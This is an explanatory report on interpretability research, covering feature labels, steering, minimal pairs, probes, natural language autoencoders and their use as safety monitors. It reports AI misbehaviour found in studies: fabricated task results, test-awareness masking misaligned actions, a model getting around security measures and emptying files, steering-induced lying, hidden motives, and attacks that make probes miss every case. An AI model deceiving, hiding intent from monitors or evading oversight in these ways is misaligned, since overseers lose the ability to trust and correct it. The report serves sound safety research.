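Two passages about different subjects differ in many ways, so a difference in activation could have many causes. A minimal pair consists of two inputs that differ only in the concept being tested. Linguists have long used such pairs to find which differences in sound change a word's meaning.

Minimal pairs can distinguish two invented components from earlier in the report. One adds 2 to its activation for legal vocabulary and 2 for a mention of money, while the other adds 4 only if both are present. Four short sentences, ignoring other influences on the activation, are enough to separate them:

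| Sentence | Adds the two | Needs both |
|---|---|---|
| The lessee shall forthwith surrender £500. | 4 | 4 |
| The lessee shall forthwith surrender the keys. | 2 | 0 |
| My flatmate has to hand over £500 today. | 2 | 0 |
| My flatmate has to hand over the keys today. | 0 | 0 |

For the component that adds the two, changing "the keys" to "£500" raises the activation by 2 in either kind of sentence. For the component that needs both, the same change raises the activation by 4 in the legal sentence and has no effect in the informal one.

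Pairs also remove much of the variation due to other causes, because most of u is the same in both sentences. If the correlation between u in the two versions is 0.9, the difference between them has a tenth of the variance it would have for two unrelated passages, so the researcher needs only a tenth as many pairs. In a model that processes text from left to right, the activations are identical up to the first changed word.

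But an edit rarely changes only one thing. "£500" adds a currency sign and digits as well as money, so the researcher should also try "500 leaflets". The legal and informal sentences in the table are a much less controlled comparison than "£500" and "the keys" because they differ in nearly every word. Effects can also depend on the surrounding sentence, so the researcher should repeat each edit in many sentences. Even a perfect set of pairs wouldn't show how common the concept is or how many kinds of text without the concept activate the component.

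### Changing the component instead

Everything so far concerns which inputs activate a component. To find out whether the model uses that activation, researchers can set it to zero (ablation), increase it (steering) or replace it with the value from another input, and then run the rest of the model.

Early results from vision models gave reason to doubt that neurons that clearly respond more strongly to some inputs than to others are especially important. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a 2018 study in which networks with more selective neurons generalised no better than others, and sometimes worse. In language models the evidence was mixed. Removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" barely affected one network's ability to recognise sentiment, but another study found that removing neurons selective for linguistic properties did more harm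 than removing less selective ones.

Ablation also has a limitation, because the network learned to work with the neuron in place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks that were discouraged from developing selective neurons. These networks performed about as well as ordinary ones, and sometimes better. In their 2020 paper, they recommend making predictions precise enough to be proven wrong. For example, removing neurons selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, and removing more selective neurons should reduce it more.

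Huang and colleagues applied a similar standard to OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL in 2023. They used templates such as "The year after Y is", so that inputs differed only in Y. If a neuron represents years, the researcher can run the model on 2000, record the neuron's activation, and insert that value while the model processes 2023. The model should then answer 2001 instead of 2024. In symbols, for a base input b and a source input s, the test is whether

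M(b, with neuron a set to its value on s) = M(s)

The score is the share of input pairs for which this holds.

They didn't expect one neuron to represent a whole concept, so they also changed groups of neurons with similar labels. The tasks involved numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, such as converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capital cities. Choosing neurons by how confidently their labels matched the concept generally worked no better than choosing at random, although labels about numbers did somewhat better. Choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words in the test inputs worked far better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations produced about 80% of the effect of changing the whole layer.

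So activations did help find neurons that mattered, but the labels left out much of that information. Huang and colleagues never found a task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the predicted way. This may be due as much to the neurons as to the labels, since a network that spreads a concept over hundreds of neurons can often behave much the same after one of them is changed.

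### Describing features by their effects

Since 2025, several groups have written labels based on a feature's effect on the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues test two ways to do this. The first needs no input text. It multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into scores for possible next words, then lists the words with the highest and lowest scores. The second increases the feature's activation on 32 short prompts and lists the words whose scores change most. In both cases, a language model then writes a label from the list.

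The researchers judged the labels partly by steering. They gave a language model three sets of generated text, one produced while they amplified the labelled feature and two while they amplified other random features. The model had to pick the set that fitted the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For SAE features in Gemma 2's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, labels based on top examples succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% for labels based on outputs. The top-example labels did better on the test with newly written sentences. Combining top examples with output words raised the pass rate on that test from about 57% to 67%, so information about outputs also helped to predict which inputs activate a feature.

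The two kinds of information can complement each other. For example, one feature activates on text about business competition and makes words about war more likely. Either description alone would be misleading, but together they suggest that the feature relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

The researchers compared the two kinds of label for 100 features. The labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output label was more general, for another 23%, each label described a different part of a larger idea, and for 13%, the labels had no clear connection. The researchers included only labels that had passed both tests, so the two kinds probably disagree more often than these figures suggest.

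Output-based labels can also help with features that have no top examples. Neuronpedia lists some features as "dead" because nothing in its corpus activates them. Using words that such features promote or suppress, Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features they tried, but only 9% of those in SAEs trained on the outputs of one kind of layer. Most of the successful prompts were a single word after the marker that begins a text. These results show that the features can activate, but not that they do so in ordinary writing.

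*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures how often a feature's input and output match the same words. Each feature has a list of the 20 words its direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating words that appear in this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the likelihood that the model follows "In my experience," with a word from the list.

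Few of the 6,800 features had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high mainly in early layers, output scores mainly in late ones, and both were low in the middle. One early-layer feature activates on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it moderately didn't make the model write "primary", and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. One late-layer feature has an input score of 0 but an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

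The input score only detects features that activate on the same words they promote, so the second feature may respond to something recognisable despite its input score of 0. For example, it may activate on words that often come before "hair", as the "say 8" feature in the first section activated on the token before an 8.

Arad and colleagues recommend choosing features for steering by output score, and report that this makes SAE steering two to three times better on a public benchmark. Much of that gain comes from comparing their results with another group's published scores. In their own runs without the filter, the average score was 0.293 at one layer and 0.387 at another. The strictest filter raised these averages to 0.546 and 0.470, improvements of about 86% and 21%.

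### When a change takes the model outside its normal range

An intervention shows what happens when someone changes a component, but the model may never make that change itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. They tested three common methods, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

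Combining natural values can still give an unnatural result. Suppose a model's activations on one kind of input always lie within a distance of 1 from some centre. Measured from that centre, one input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Taking the first number from the first input and the second number from the second input gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, so the model never produces it on this kind of input.

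Grant and colleagues consider this harmless if later layers ignore the difference. It becomes a problem if the unusual combination activates a part of the network that is normally inactive. That part could produce the predicted output, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model normally works this way. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed how such a part can make an experiment succeed, but Wu and colleagues disputed how common the problem is in practice.

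The strength of an intervention can also change what a component appears to represent. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) examines a feature of a small Qwen model whose top examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strong amplification of the feature reduced this to zero. At half that strength, the model sometimes took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher. The stronger setting was a large disturbance, adding a vector nearly two-thirds as long as the model's average activation at that layer.

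Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, and a search through 50 of the model's features found no other coherent switch of this kind. A similar change in a Gemma model was cleaner. These cases show that testing only one steering strength can be misleading, but not that it usually is. The standard checks for broken text also failed to flag some sets of answers whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal.

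A random direction of similar strength is a useful control. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features together, 7 of 72 answers contained placeholders instead of real content. Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount produced placeholders in 6 of 2,400 answers, so the size of the disturbance alone can't explain them. Random directions still made the vocabulary less varied, so comparing a steered model only with an undisturbed one would overstate the feature's specific effect.

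### Averages that hide opposite effects

Even a modest, well-controlled intervention can affect different inputs differently. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured this for directions built from pairs of answers. For each question, they subtracted the model's activations on one answer from those on the other, then averaged the differences across questions. They added various multiples of this average to the model's activations while it answered new questions. They defined "steerability" as the slope of the model's preference for the intended answer against the amount added.

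One study tested two chat models on 40 sets of questions about traits such as willingness to accept correction. The effect of steering varied widely across the inputs within every set. In several sets, steering moved the model away from the intended answer on almost half of the inputs.

An average can hide this. If the slope is 2 on 60 inputs and −1 on 40, the average slope is 0.8, and a graph of average behaviour rises smoothly. Someone who saw only the graph might conclude that the direction makes the model more willing to accept correction, although it has the opposite effect on 40% of inputs.

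Some of the variation was unrelated to the trait. On certain question sets, steering worked better when the intended answer was option B than when it was option A, though the researchers had balanced the two options when building the direction. Small samples are probably not the main reason for the unreliability. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), directions built from 150 pairs were very similar to those built from 500 on most of 36 datasets, and Tan and colleagues had about 400 pairs per set.

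Removing an SAE feature can produce the same illusion. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a feature in a model that had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The feature was involved only when the names came in a particular order, but averaging over both orders made it seem important for the whole task.

Such an average depends on the mix of inputs, so the choice of comparison population matters as much for interventions as for labels. The note recommends reporting the variance along with the mean. It also warns against trying explanations until one accounts for the variance, since one will probably fit by chance. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the subgroups before the experiment, or by testing a pattern found in one half of the data on the other half.

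### What to conclude when input and output disagree

A component can respond to one thing and cause another, just as a smoke alarm responds to smoke and produces noise. "Responds to text about scams" describes which inputs activate the component, while "makes the model write about scams" describes how its activation affects the output. Neither description implies the other, so a steering test neither confirms nor refutes a label about inputs.

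Such disagreements are common. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), several AI agents found features that separated two kinds of text almost perfectly, but very few of these features steered the model reliably. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that steering with SAE features did change the intended concept but also significantly affected unrelated ones.

A component that reliably responds to a concept can still serve as a detector even if changing it has no effect. The model may not use the component, or other components may compensate for the change. Removing several related components together can help distinguish these cases. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a direction that a simple classifier had learned from a model's activations. Removing the whole direction changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing the 16 SAE features most closely aligned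 with it changed behaviour on only 6.8%. Removing another 16, chosen for both their alignment and the output's sensitivity to them, changed it on 12.1%, and removing random features changed it on 0.7%. The model was using the direction, but similarity to the direction was a poor guide to which features had the most effect.

If changing a component has the predicted effect but the component doesn't respond to the concept, the label needs to describe the effect on the output. "Makes 'hair' more likely" is accurate for the late feature in Gemma, while "hair" would lead readers to expect the feature to activate on the word. Before accepting the new label, a researcher should repeat the test at strengths the component reaches naturally. Setting the component to zero on inputs that activate it shows whether the model relies on it there. Raising it to an ordinary level on other inputs shows whether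 that level is enough to produce the effect.

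## What safety claims need beyond top examples

Developers now cite components as evidence about whether a model is safe, and the gap between what a component responds to and what it causes matters more there. Suppose the strongest examples for a component are all about deception. A developer might go on to make any of these claims:

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "The model has a component for deception" | High precision, and tests that rule out rival labels |
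| "This component will flag deception" | High recall on realistic cases, with a tolerable number of false alarms |
| "The component was inactive, so the model wasn't deceiving anyone" | Recall close to 100% |
| "The component causes the deception" | An intervention |

Top examples give some support to the first claim and very little to the others. The claims also don't follow from one another. For example, activating a component might reliably make a model deceive people, yet the component could be inactive during most of the model's deception because other parts of the network can also cause deception.

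"Deception" also means something different in the first claim than in the others. The top examples from a corpus of web text will mostly show people or fictional characters deceiving one another, whereas the other claims are about deception by the model. Templeton and colleagues similarly distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. Their "treacherous turns" feature has top examples about prosecutors who break their word and companies that bring in advertising once they dominate a market. Those examples fit the label, but they don't show whether the feature activates when the model plans to betray someone.

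Recall is also harder to measure for a concept like deception. A reader can see that a passage is about scams, but whether a model is deceiving someone depends partly on what the model knows, which the component was supposed to reveal. Researchers therefore build situations in which they already know whether the model is being deceptive. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a small model clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it made up a result without admitting it.

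### What an inactive component shows

Suppose a concept occurs in 1% of a million inputs. A component activates on 3,000 inputs, and 2,850 of them contain the concept.

| | Component active | Component inactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Concept present** | 2,850 | 7,150 |
| **Concept absent** | 150 | 989,850 |

Precision is 95%, so the top 20 examples could easily all contain the concept. Even 20 active inputs chosen at random would all contain it about 36% of the time, and the strongest ones usually fit a label better than the rest. But recall is only 28.5%. The concept appears in 1% of all inputs and in 0.72% of the 997,000 inputs on which the component is inactive. An activation would therefore be a good warning that the concept is present, but inactivity would be almost useless for ruling it out.

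In general, if p is the probability of the concept beforehand, R is recall and F is the share of inputs without the concept that activate the component, then

P(concept | inactive) = p(1 − R) / (p(1 − R) + (1 − p)(1 − F))

When F is close to zero, as it is here, the results are:

| Recall | Starting from 1% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 28.5% | 0.72% | 42% |
| 90% | 0.10% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 1% |

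The last column is for an investigator who already has good reason to suspect the model. Even with 90% recall, the chance of deception when the component is inactive is 9%, which seems far too high to justify ending the investigation.

A long answer gives a component many chances to activate. A component with an independent 28.5% chance of activating on each sentence of a ten-sentence deception would activate at least once about 97% of the time. But the misses probably aren't independent. If another feature has absorbed that kind of deception, the component could miss all ten sentences. A long answer also gives the component more chances to raise a false alarm.

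Showing that recall is close to 100% takes many tests. If a component misses a share m of cases, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on m of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no misses, the limit is about 15% after 20 tests, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000. A single miss in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%.

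Test cases of the concept have to be chosen without looking at the component, so the top 20 examples don't count. Rewording prompts also adds less evidence than the same number of new scenarios would. If 300 test prompts reword ten scenarios, and the component responds the same way to every version of a scenario, there are effectively only ten tests, and the miss rate could be as high as 26%.

The same rule applies to counts of bad behaviour, but the limit it gives doesn't account for whether the model suspects a test. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the developer's report on the new model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic put the model through 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misaligned actions, and it took none. By the rule of three, the true rate in scenarios like these should be below about 3%. However,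 the model said it suspected a test in over 80% of the scenarios.

Anthropic's researchers then steered the model away from directions in its activations that they thought represented this suspicion. Some came from the difference between a sentence introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. The model voiced less suspicion, and with some directions the rate of misaligned actions rose to 8% or 9%, though it stayed between 0 and 5% in most settings. Steering with random directions had neither effect.

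The 3% limit may have been right for a model that recognised the tests, but it didn't hold for one that recognised them less often. Anthropic's reading is fairly reassuring. Even at its worst, the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, at about 11%, and the company thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. The evidence for a causal effect is good by the standards of this field, because it includes an intervention and a random control, and none of it depends on a label written from top examples. It is still uncertain whether a steered model behaves as an unsteered one would if it believed the scenario was real.

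### Labels and steering in published safety work

Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet brought safety-relevant features to wide attention. It reported features for backdoors in code, biological weapons, sycophancy, secrecy and power-seeking, among others. For most of the features it discussed, it gave examples from the 20 inputs that activated the feature most, and the results of steering.

Steering the unsafe-code feature to five times its highest observed activation made Claude write code with a buffer overflow, a classic security flaw. Steering the secrecy feature to the same multiple made Claude plan in its scratchpad to lie to the user. These results are strong evidence that the labels aren't coincidences, and they show that the features can cause the behaviour, but not that they do so in ordinary use, when activations are much lower.

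Templeton and colleagues tested one label more thoroughly. Their feature activated on a misspelled variable name in Python, so they tried it on similar bugs in two other programming languages, typos in English prose, division by zero and invalid inputs to functions. It activated on everything except the English typos. These cases distinguish "code errors" from rival labels such as "typos" and "Python". The researchers write that they haven't shown that the feature covers every kind of code error, and they suspect that many features together do. So they had good evidence for the first kind of claim and did not make the third.

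*Scaling Monosemanticity* found recall harder to measure because it is difficult to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way. As a basic check, the paper used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every one. That is encouraging for a landmark with a proper name, but there is no equivalent text for testing whether a feature detects a model's deception.

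A dictionary may also have no feature for the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE, which had 34 million features. Concepts that were rare in the training data tended to lack features. If no "deception" feature activates, the SAE may never have learned a feature for that kind of deception.

A feature's activation also doesn't prove bad intent. When people asked Claude about itself, features for destructive AI, consciousness and entrapment activated. The model might use a feature for harmful AI while describing itself as harmless. Templeton and colleagues write that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety".

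OpenAI researchers used broader evidence for a label in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Emergent misalignment occurs when developers train a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and it starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. The paper's "toxic persona" feature was the one that most effectively steered the original model towards misalignment. Its label rests on three kinds of evidence:

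- In the base model's training data, the strongest examples were mostly quotes from morally questionable characters.
- In a public collection of chats, the feature responded to jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. It responded most strongly to those that tried to give the assistant a new character.
- When the researchers raised the feature's activation, the model's answers fitted the label.

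Using two corpora and two versions of the model improves on a single top-k list, given how often labels change with the corpus. The intervention supports the causal claim. But both sets of examples still come from the top of the activation range, and "villains' dialogue" or "playing a character" might fit many of them. Role-play prompts with kind characters would help separate these labels. Using the feature as a monitor would also require knowing how many misaligned answers leave it inactive, which steering can't measure.

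A follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), shows how labels can influence which features researchers study. For each subject area, it ranked features by how much their activations changed with misaligned training, using a comparison designed to cancel out changes due to the subject itself. It kept the features with the 200 largest increases and the 200 largest decreases. The researchers then selected features by hand, giving priority to those with labels about jailbreaks, harmful content, manipulation, mockery or refusal.

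The first step correctly compares one kind of training with another. The second selects features by their labels, so it is unsurprising that the final list looks sinister. Steering can still show that the chosen features matter, but it can't show that features with duller labels matter less. One way to test that is to steer an equal number of features chosen from the same rankings without reading their labels.

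### Turning features into monitors

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how the company's researchers usually work back from bad behaviour to features. They find transcripts in which a model did something concerning, identify important active features, and may then use those features to monitor other transcripts.

Studying only the features active in concerning transcripts again selects on the outcome, which is now the model's behaviour. A feature for distress could be active in every concerning transcript and also in most harmless ones about the same task. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features, which provides the missing comparison.

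Some selection is unavoidable, because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. One experiment averaged a model's activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the sparse autoencoder. A judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the turn 77% of the time. But when the judge had to pick the right turn out of ten from the features alone, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones. Averaging seems to bring out the general character of a turn but lose details, which could include a brief deception.

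*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a large-scale monitor used during training. It flagged transcripts in which a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile, which helped uncover episodes of manipulation and of the model getting around security measures. In one, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" activated on words such as "dishonest" while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. The feature may just respond to moral vocabulary, which would seriously weaken it as evidence that the model felt guilty or knew it was doing wrong. This hardly affects its use for finding the transcript, since anyone can read what the model did with the files.

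Reviewers can't tell from flagged transcripts how many problems the monitor misses, and a small random sample of unflagged ones gives only a loose bound. Suppose a monitor flags 10,000 of a million transcripts, and reviewers confirm 500 real problems. They then read 300 random unflagged transcripts and find no problems. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the 990,000 unflagged transcripts, or 9,900, could still contain a problem, so recall could be as low as about 5%. A weighted sample that draws more heavily on suspicious transcripts would narrow this range, as would planting known cases.

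### SAE features against ordinary probes

Researchers who have labelled examples can build a monitor from a linear probe instead of SAE features. The probe is a simple classifier that finds the direction in the activations that best separates the two groups of examples. Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared how well the two approaches detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B.

Smith and colleagues took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. They added jailbreaks to harmful requests, and turned some harmful-looking text into innocent requests, for example by asking how many words it contained. The 3,850 requests in the final test came from other datasets and included jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared among the 4,046 training examples. So the test measured performance on unfamiliar cases, which a safety monitor needs to handle.

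The probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Classifier | Familiar requests | Unfamiliar requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Best single SAE feature | Couldn't fit even the training data | Below the linear probe, though close in some cases |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse |
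| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |

The last row is for the original SAEs. Training them further on chat data reduced that gap to 0.039 and roughly halved the gap for probes that used SAE features directly. Since even a probe with access to the whole reconstruction did worse, the SAE must have discarded some information that helps with unfamiliar requests, and a better label for an existing feature couldn't restore it.

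Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, that a few interpretable features would be less likely than a probe to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. They suggest several reasons for the result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some altogether. The SAE may also represent accidental patterns as well as it represents real ones.

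Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argues that the experiment is weak evidence about SAEs in particular. Marks thinks that even a perfect SAE might not help a sparse probe generalise better, and that a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones the probe may rely on. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so a large gap still counts against SAEs. Another participant suggested that the SAE might have found the model's own concept, which could differ slightly from the benchmark's category.

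That last possibility would make the SAE more faithful to the model but a worse monitor, because a monitor has to detect what people consider harmful. Other evidence mostly supports DeepMind's finding. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research also found ordinary probes better at detecting deceptive behaviour, while a study of biological misuse found SAE features slightly better.

SAE features did help researchers find a flaw in the training data. A feature for question marks separated the two training datasets very well, because only the harmless requests included questions. The researchers removed this pattern, which would otherwise have misled the linear probe too, so the probe's success is partly due to reading SAE features. Earlier work had found similar flaws by reading the top examples for a linear probe.

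Even a probe with an AUROC of 0.999 can raise mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with this AUROC that catches 99% of harmful requests will also flag about 2% of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, only about 1 in 22 flagged requests will be harmful. By December 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical safety problems directly.

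### Looking for a hidden objective

An audit can test interpretability tools without relying on anyone's opinion of a label. Researchers train a model to have a hidden motive and see whether an auditor can find it. Anthropic researchers published an auditing game of this kind in 2025. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version whose target was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. The auditor had to identify the single motive behind all of them.

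In the earlier experiments, some interpretability tools had enabled auditors to win, but mainly by helping them trace the behaviour to the training data that caused it. Marks says semantic search, which finds text by meaning without looking inside the model, was a good baseline, and concludes that the training data were easier to understand without interpretability than the team had realised. The study therefore supports the claim that SAE features can lead an auditor to a hidden motive, but gives less reason to think they are necessary.

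Auditors without access to the relevant training data found the model's hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time with a tool that translates activations into text, and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. This is an advance on a hard task, but an audit that finds nothing is still weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. If an auditor finds the motive in 15% of the models that have one, and never reports one that isn't there, an audit that finds nothing lowers a 10% probability of a hidden motive only to 8.6%.

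### Monitors that put activations into words

The translation tool is a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. It consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The first reads an activation and writes a short description. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

Unlike an SAE, an NLA needs no labelling afterwards. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the English description takes the place of the code. Every activation gets its own description, so there is no top-k list and no label that has to fit thousands of other inputs. In that sense, an NLA avoids the problem of selecting examples by activation.

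Anthropic has used NLAs to look for suspicions that its models don't express. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the NLA descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected a test, though it never said so. The figure was 26% on a standard set of coding problems and below 1% in real conversations. The real conversations serve as a negative control, which top-k labels usually lack, and the low rate there makes it unlikely that the tool mentions testing regardless of what the model is doing. Real coding sessions would be a closer comparison, because something about code might prompt these descriptions.

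NLA descriptions can be wrong. One claimed that the text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it didn't. An invented quotation is easy to catch by checking the text, but an invented thought is much harder. A high training reward doesn't show that a description is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to recreate the activation. In an artificial setting where the researchers knew the truth, the paired models consistently developed private codes, using false wording that the second model had learned to rely on. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), developers validate the NLAs they release by how much of the variation in the activations the reconstruction explains, so the validation repeats the training objective. SAE labels had a similar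 problem when researchers scored them on further top examples.

Selection also affects what a description leaves out. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs for 500 steps on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and measured several abilities during training. All of them improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs became worse at revealing when a text was written and what methods the model used on maths problems, even though their reconstructions kept improving. The researchers suggest that longer training may replace information useful for auditing with information more useful for reconstruction. If so, a description may omit deception only because deception contributed little to the activation.

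In a short final stage, a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, which reduced the NLA's false statements. But the NLA then mentioned concepts that researchers had injected into the model less often. In an earlier attempt, with the judge involved throughout, the descriptions became vague and hedged. This looks like a familiar trade-off, in which a cautious reader makes fewer false claims but also reports less.

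An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so reading every position in a long transcript is impractical, and someone also has to choose which positions to read. With models trained to keep a secret word, descriptions mentioned the word far more often at the start of the model's turn than anywhere else. Averaging activations over a longer stretch saved money but made the word harder to find. For the invented clerical results, averaging helped until the stretch became longer than the invented text. A monitor that reads only a few positions, or one average, can therefore miss a behaviour, depending on how long the behaviour lasts.

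In another of their tests, the task was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor any of the changes to the NLA improved performance much. Bazzani and Mossing cite other work in which several activation-based tools, including NLAs, predicted the effect of changing a prompt no better than reading the transcript did. Descriptions of a model's state may therefore be weak evidence about what caused its behaviour.

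Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic is investing in this work anyway. More of the models' thinking now happens outside their written reasoning, so monitors that read only text may catch fewer problems. Anthropic already runs monitors that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. That is consistent with using them to flag possible problems, but not with treating a description that mentions no problem as confirmation that there is none.

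### How developers defend top examples

Developers can fairly reply that they don't base safety claims on top examples alone. Templeton and colleagues added steering experiments, the persona study used two corpora and an intervention, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompts. Anthropic also says it reads NLA descriptions for recurring themes and tries to confirm findings independently before fully trusting them. On this view, top examples and descriptions supply leads, and a wrong one wastes only the time spent checking it.

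Checking each positive finding gives convincing evidence about the problems that the tools find. If a feature labelled "guilt" leads someone to a transcript in which the model destroyed files, the transcript is the evidence, and the conclusion holds even if the label is wrong. Checking does little for problems that the tools miss, because there is no lead to follow up, so it improves precision but not recall.

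Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unexpected problems, and most of it to overseeing a model's thinking when no available data isolate the kind of thinking in question. For example, it may be hard to find cases that distinguish a model that says what it believes from one that says what its user believes. Without such cases, researchers can't train an ordinary probe to tell them apart, but they also can't measure an interpretability tool's recall, so the tool may be most needed where it is hardest to validate. Another participant in the discussion doubted that this situation would arise often if researchers put enough effort into creating the data.

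A different defence is that a monitor can miss many problems and still be useful. Henry quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who sees interpretability as one layer among several and thinks it adds value if its errors differ from those of the other layers. Suppose one monitor catches 90% of problems and the component from the earlier example catches 28.5%. If their misses are independent, together they miss about 7% instead of 10%. If the component catches only problems that the first monitor already catches, it adds nothing. So developers also need to know whether the monitors miss the same cases.

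Someone can also make top examples unrepresentative on purpose, by training or altering a model so that a component's strongest inputs suggest a harmless label. Attacks can also work against ordinary probes. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues in which an attack made a probe miss every case, although the attacker needed either the probe itself or a role in training the model.
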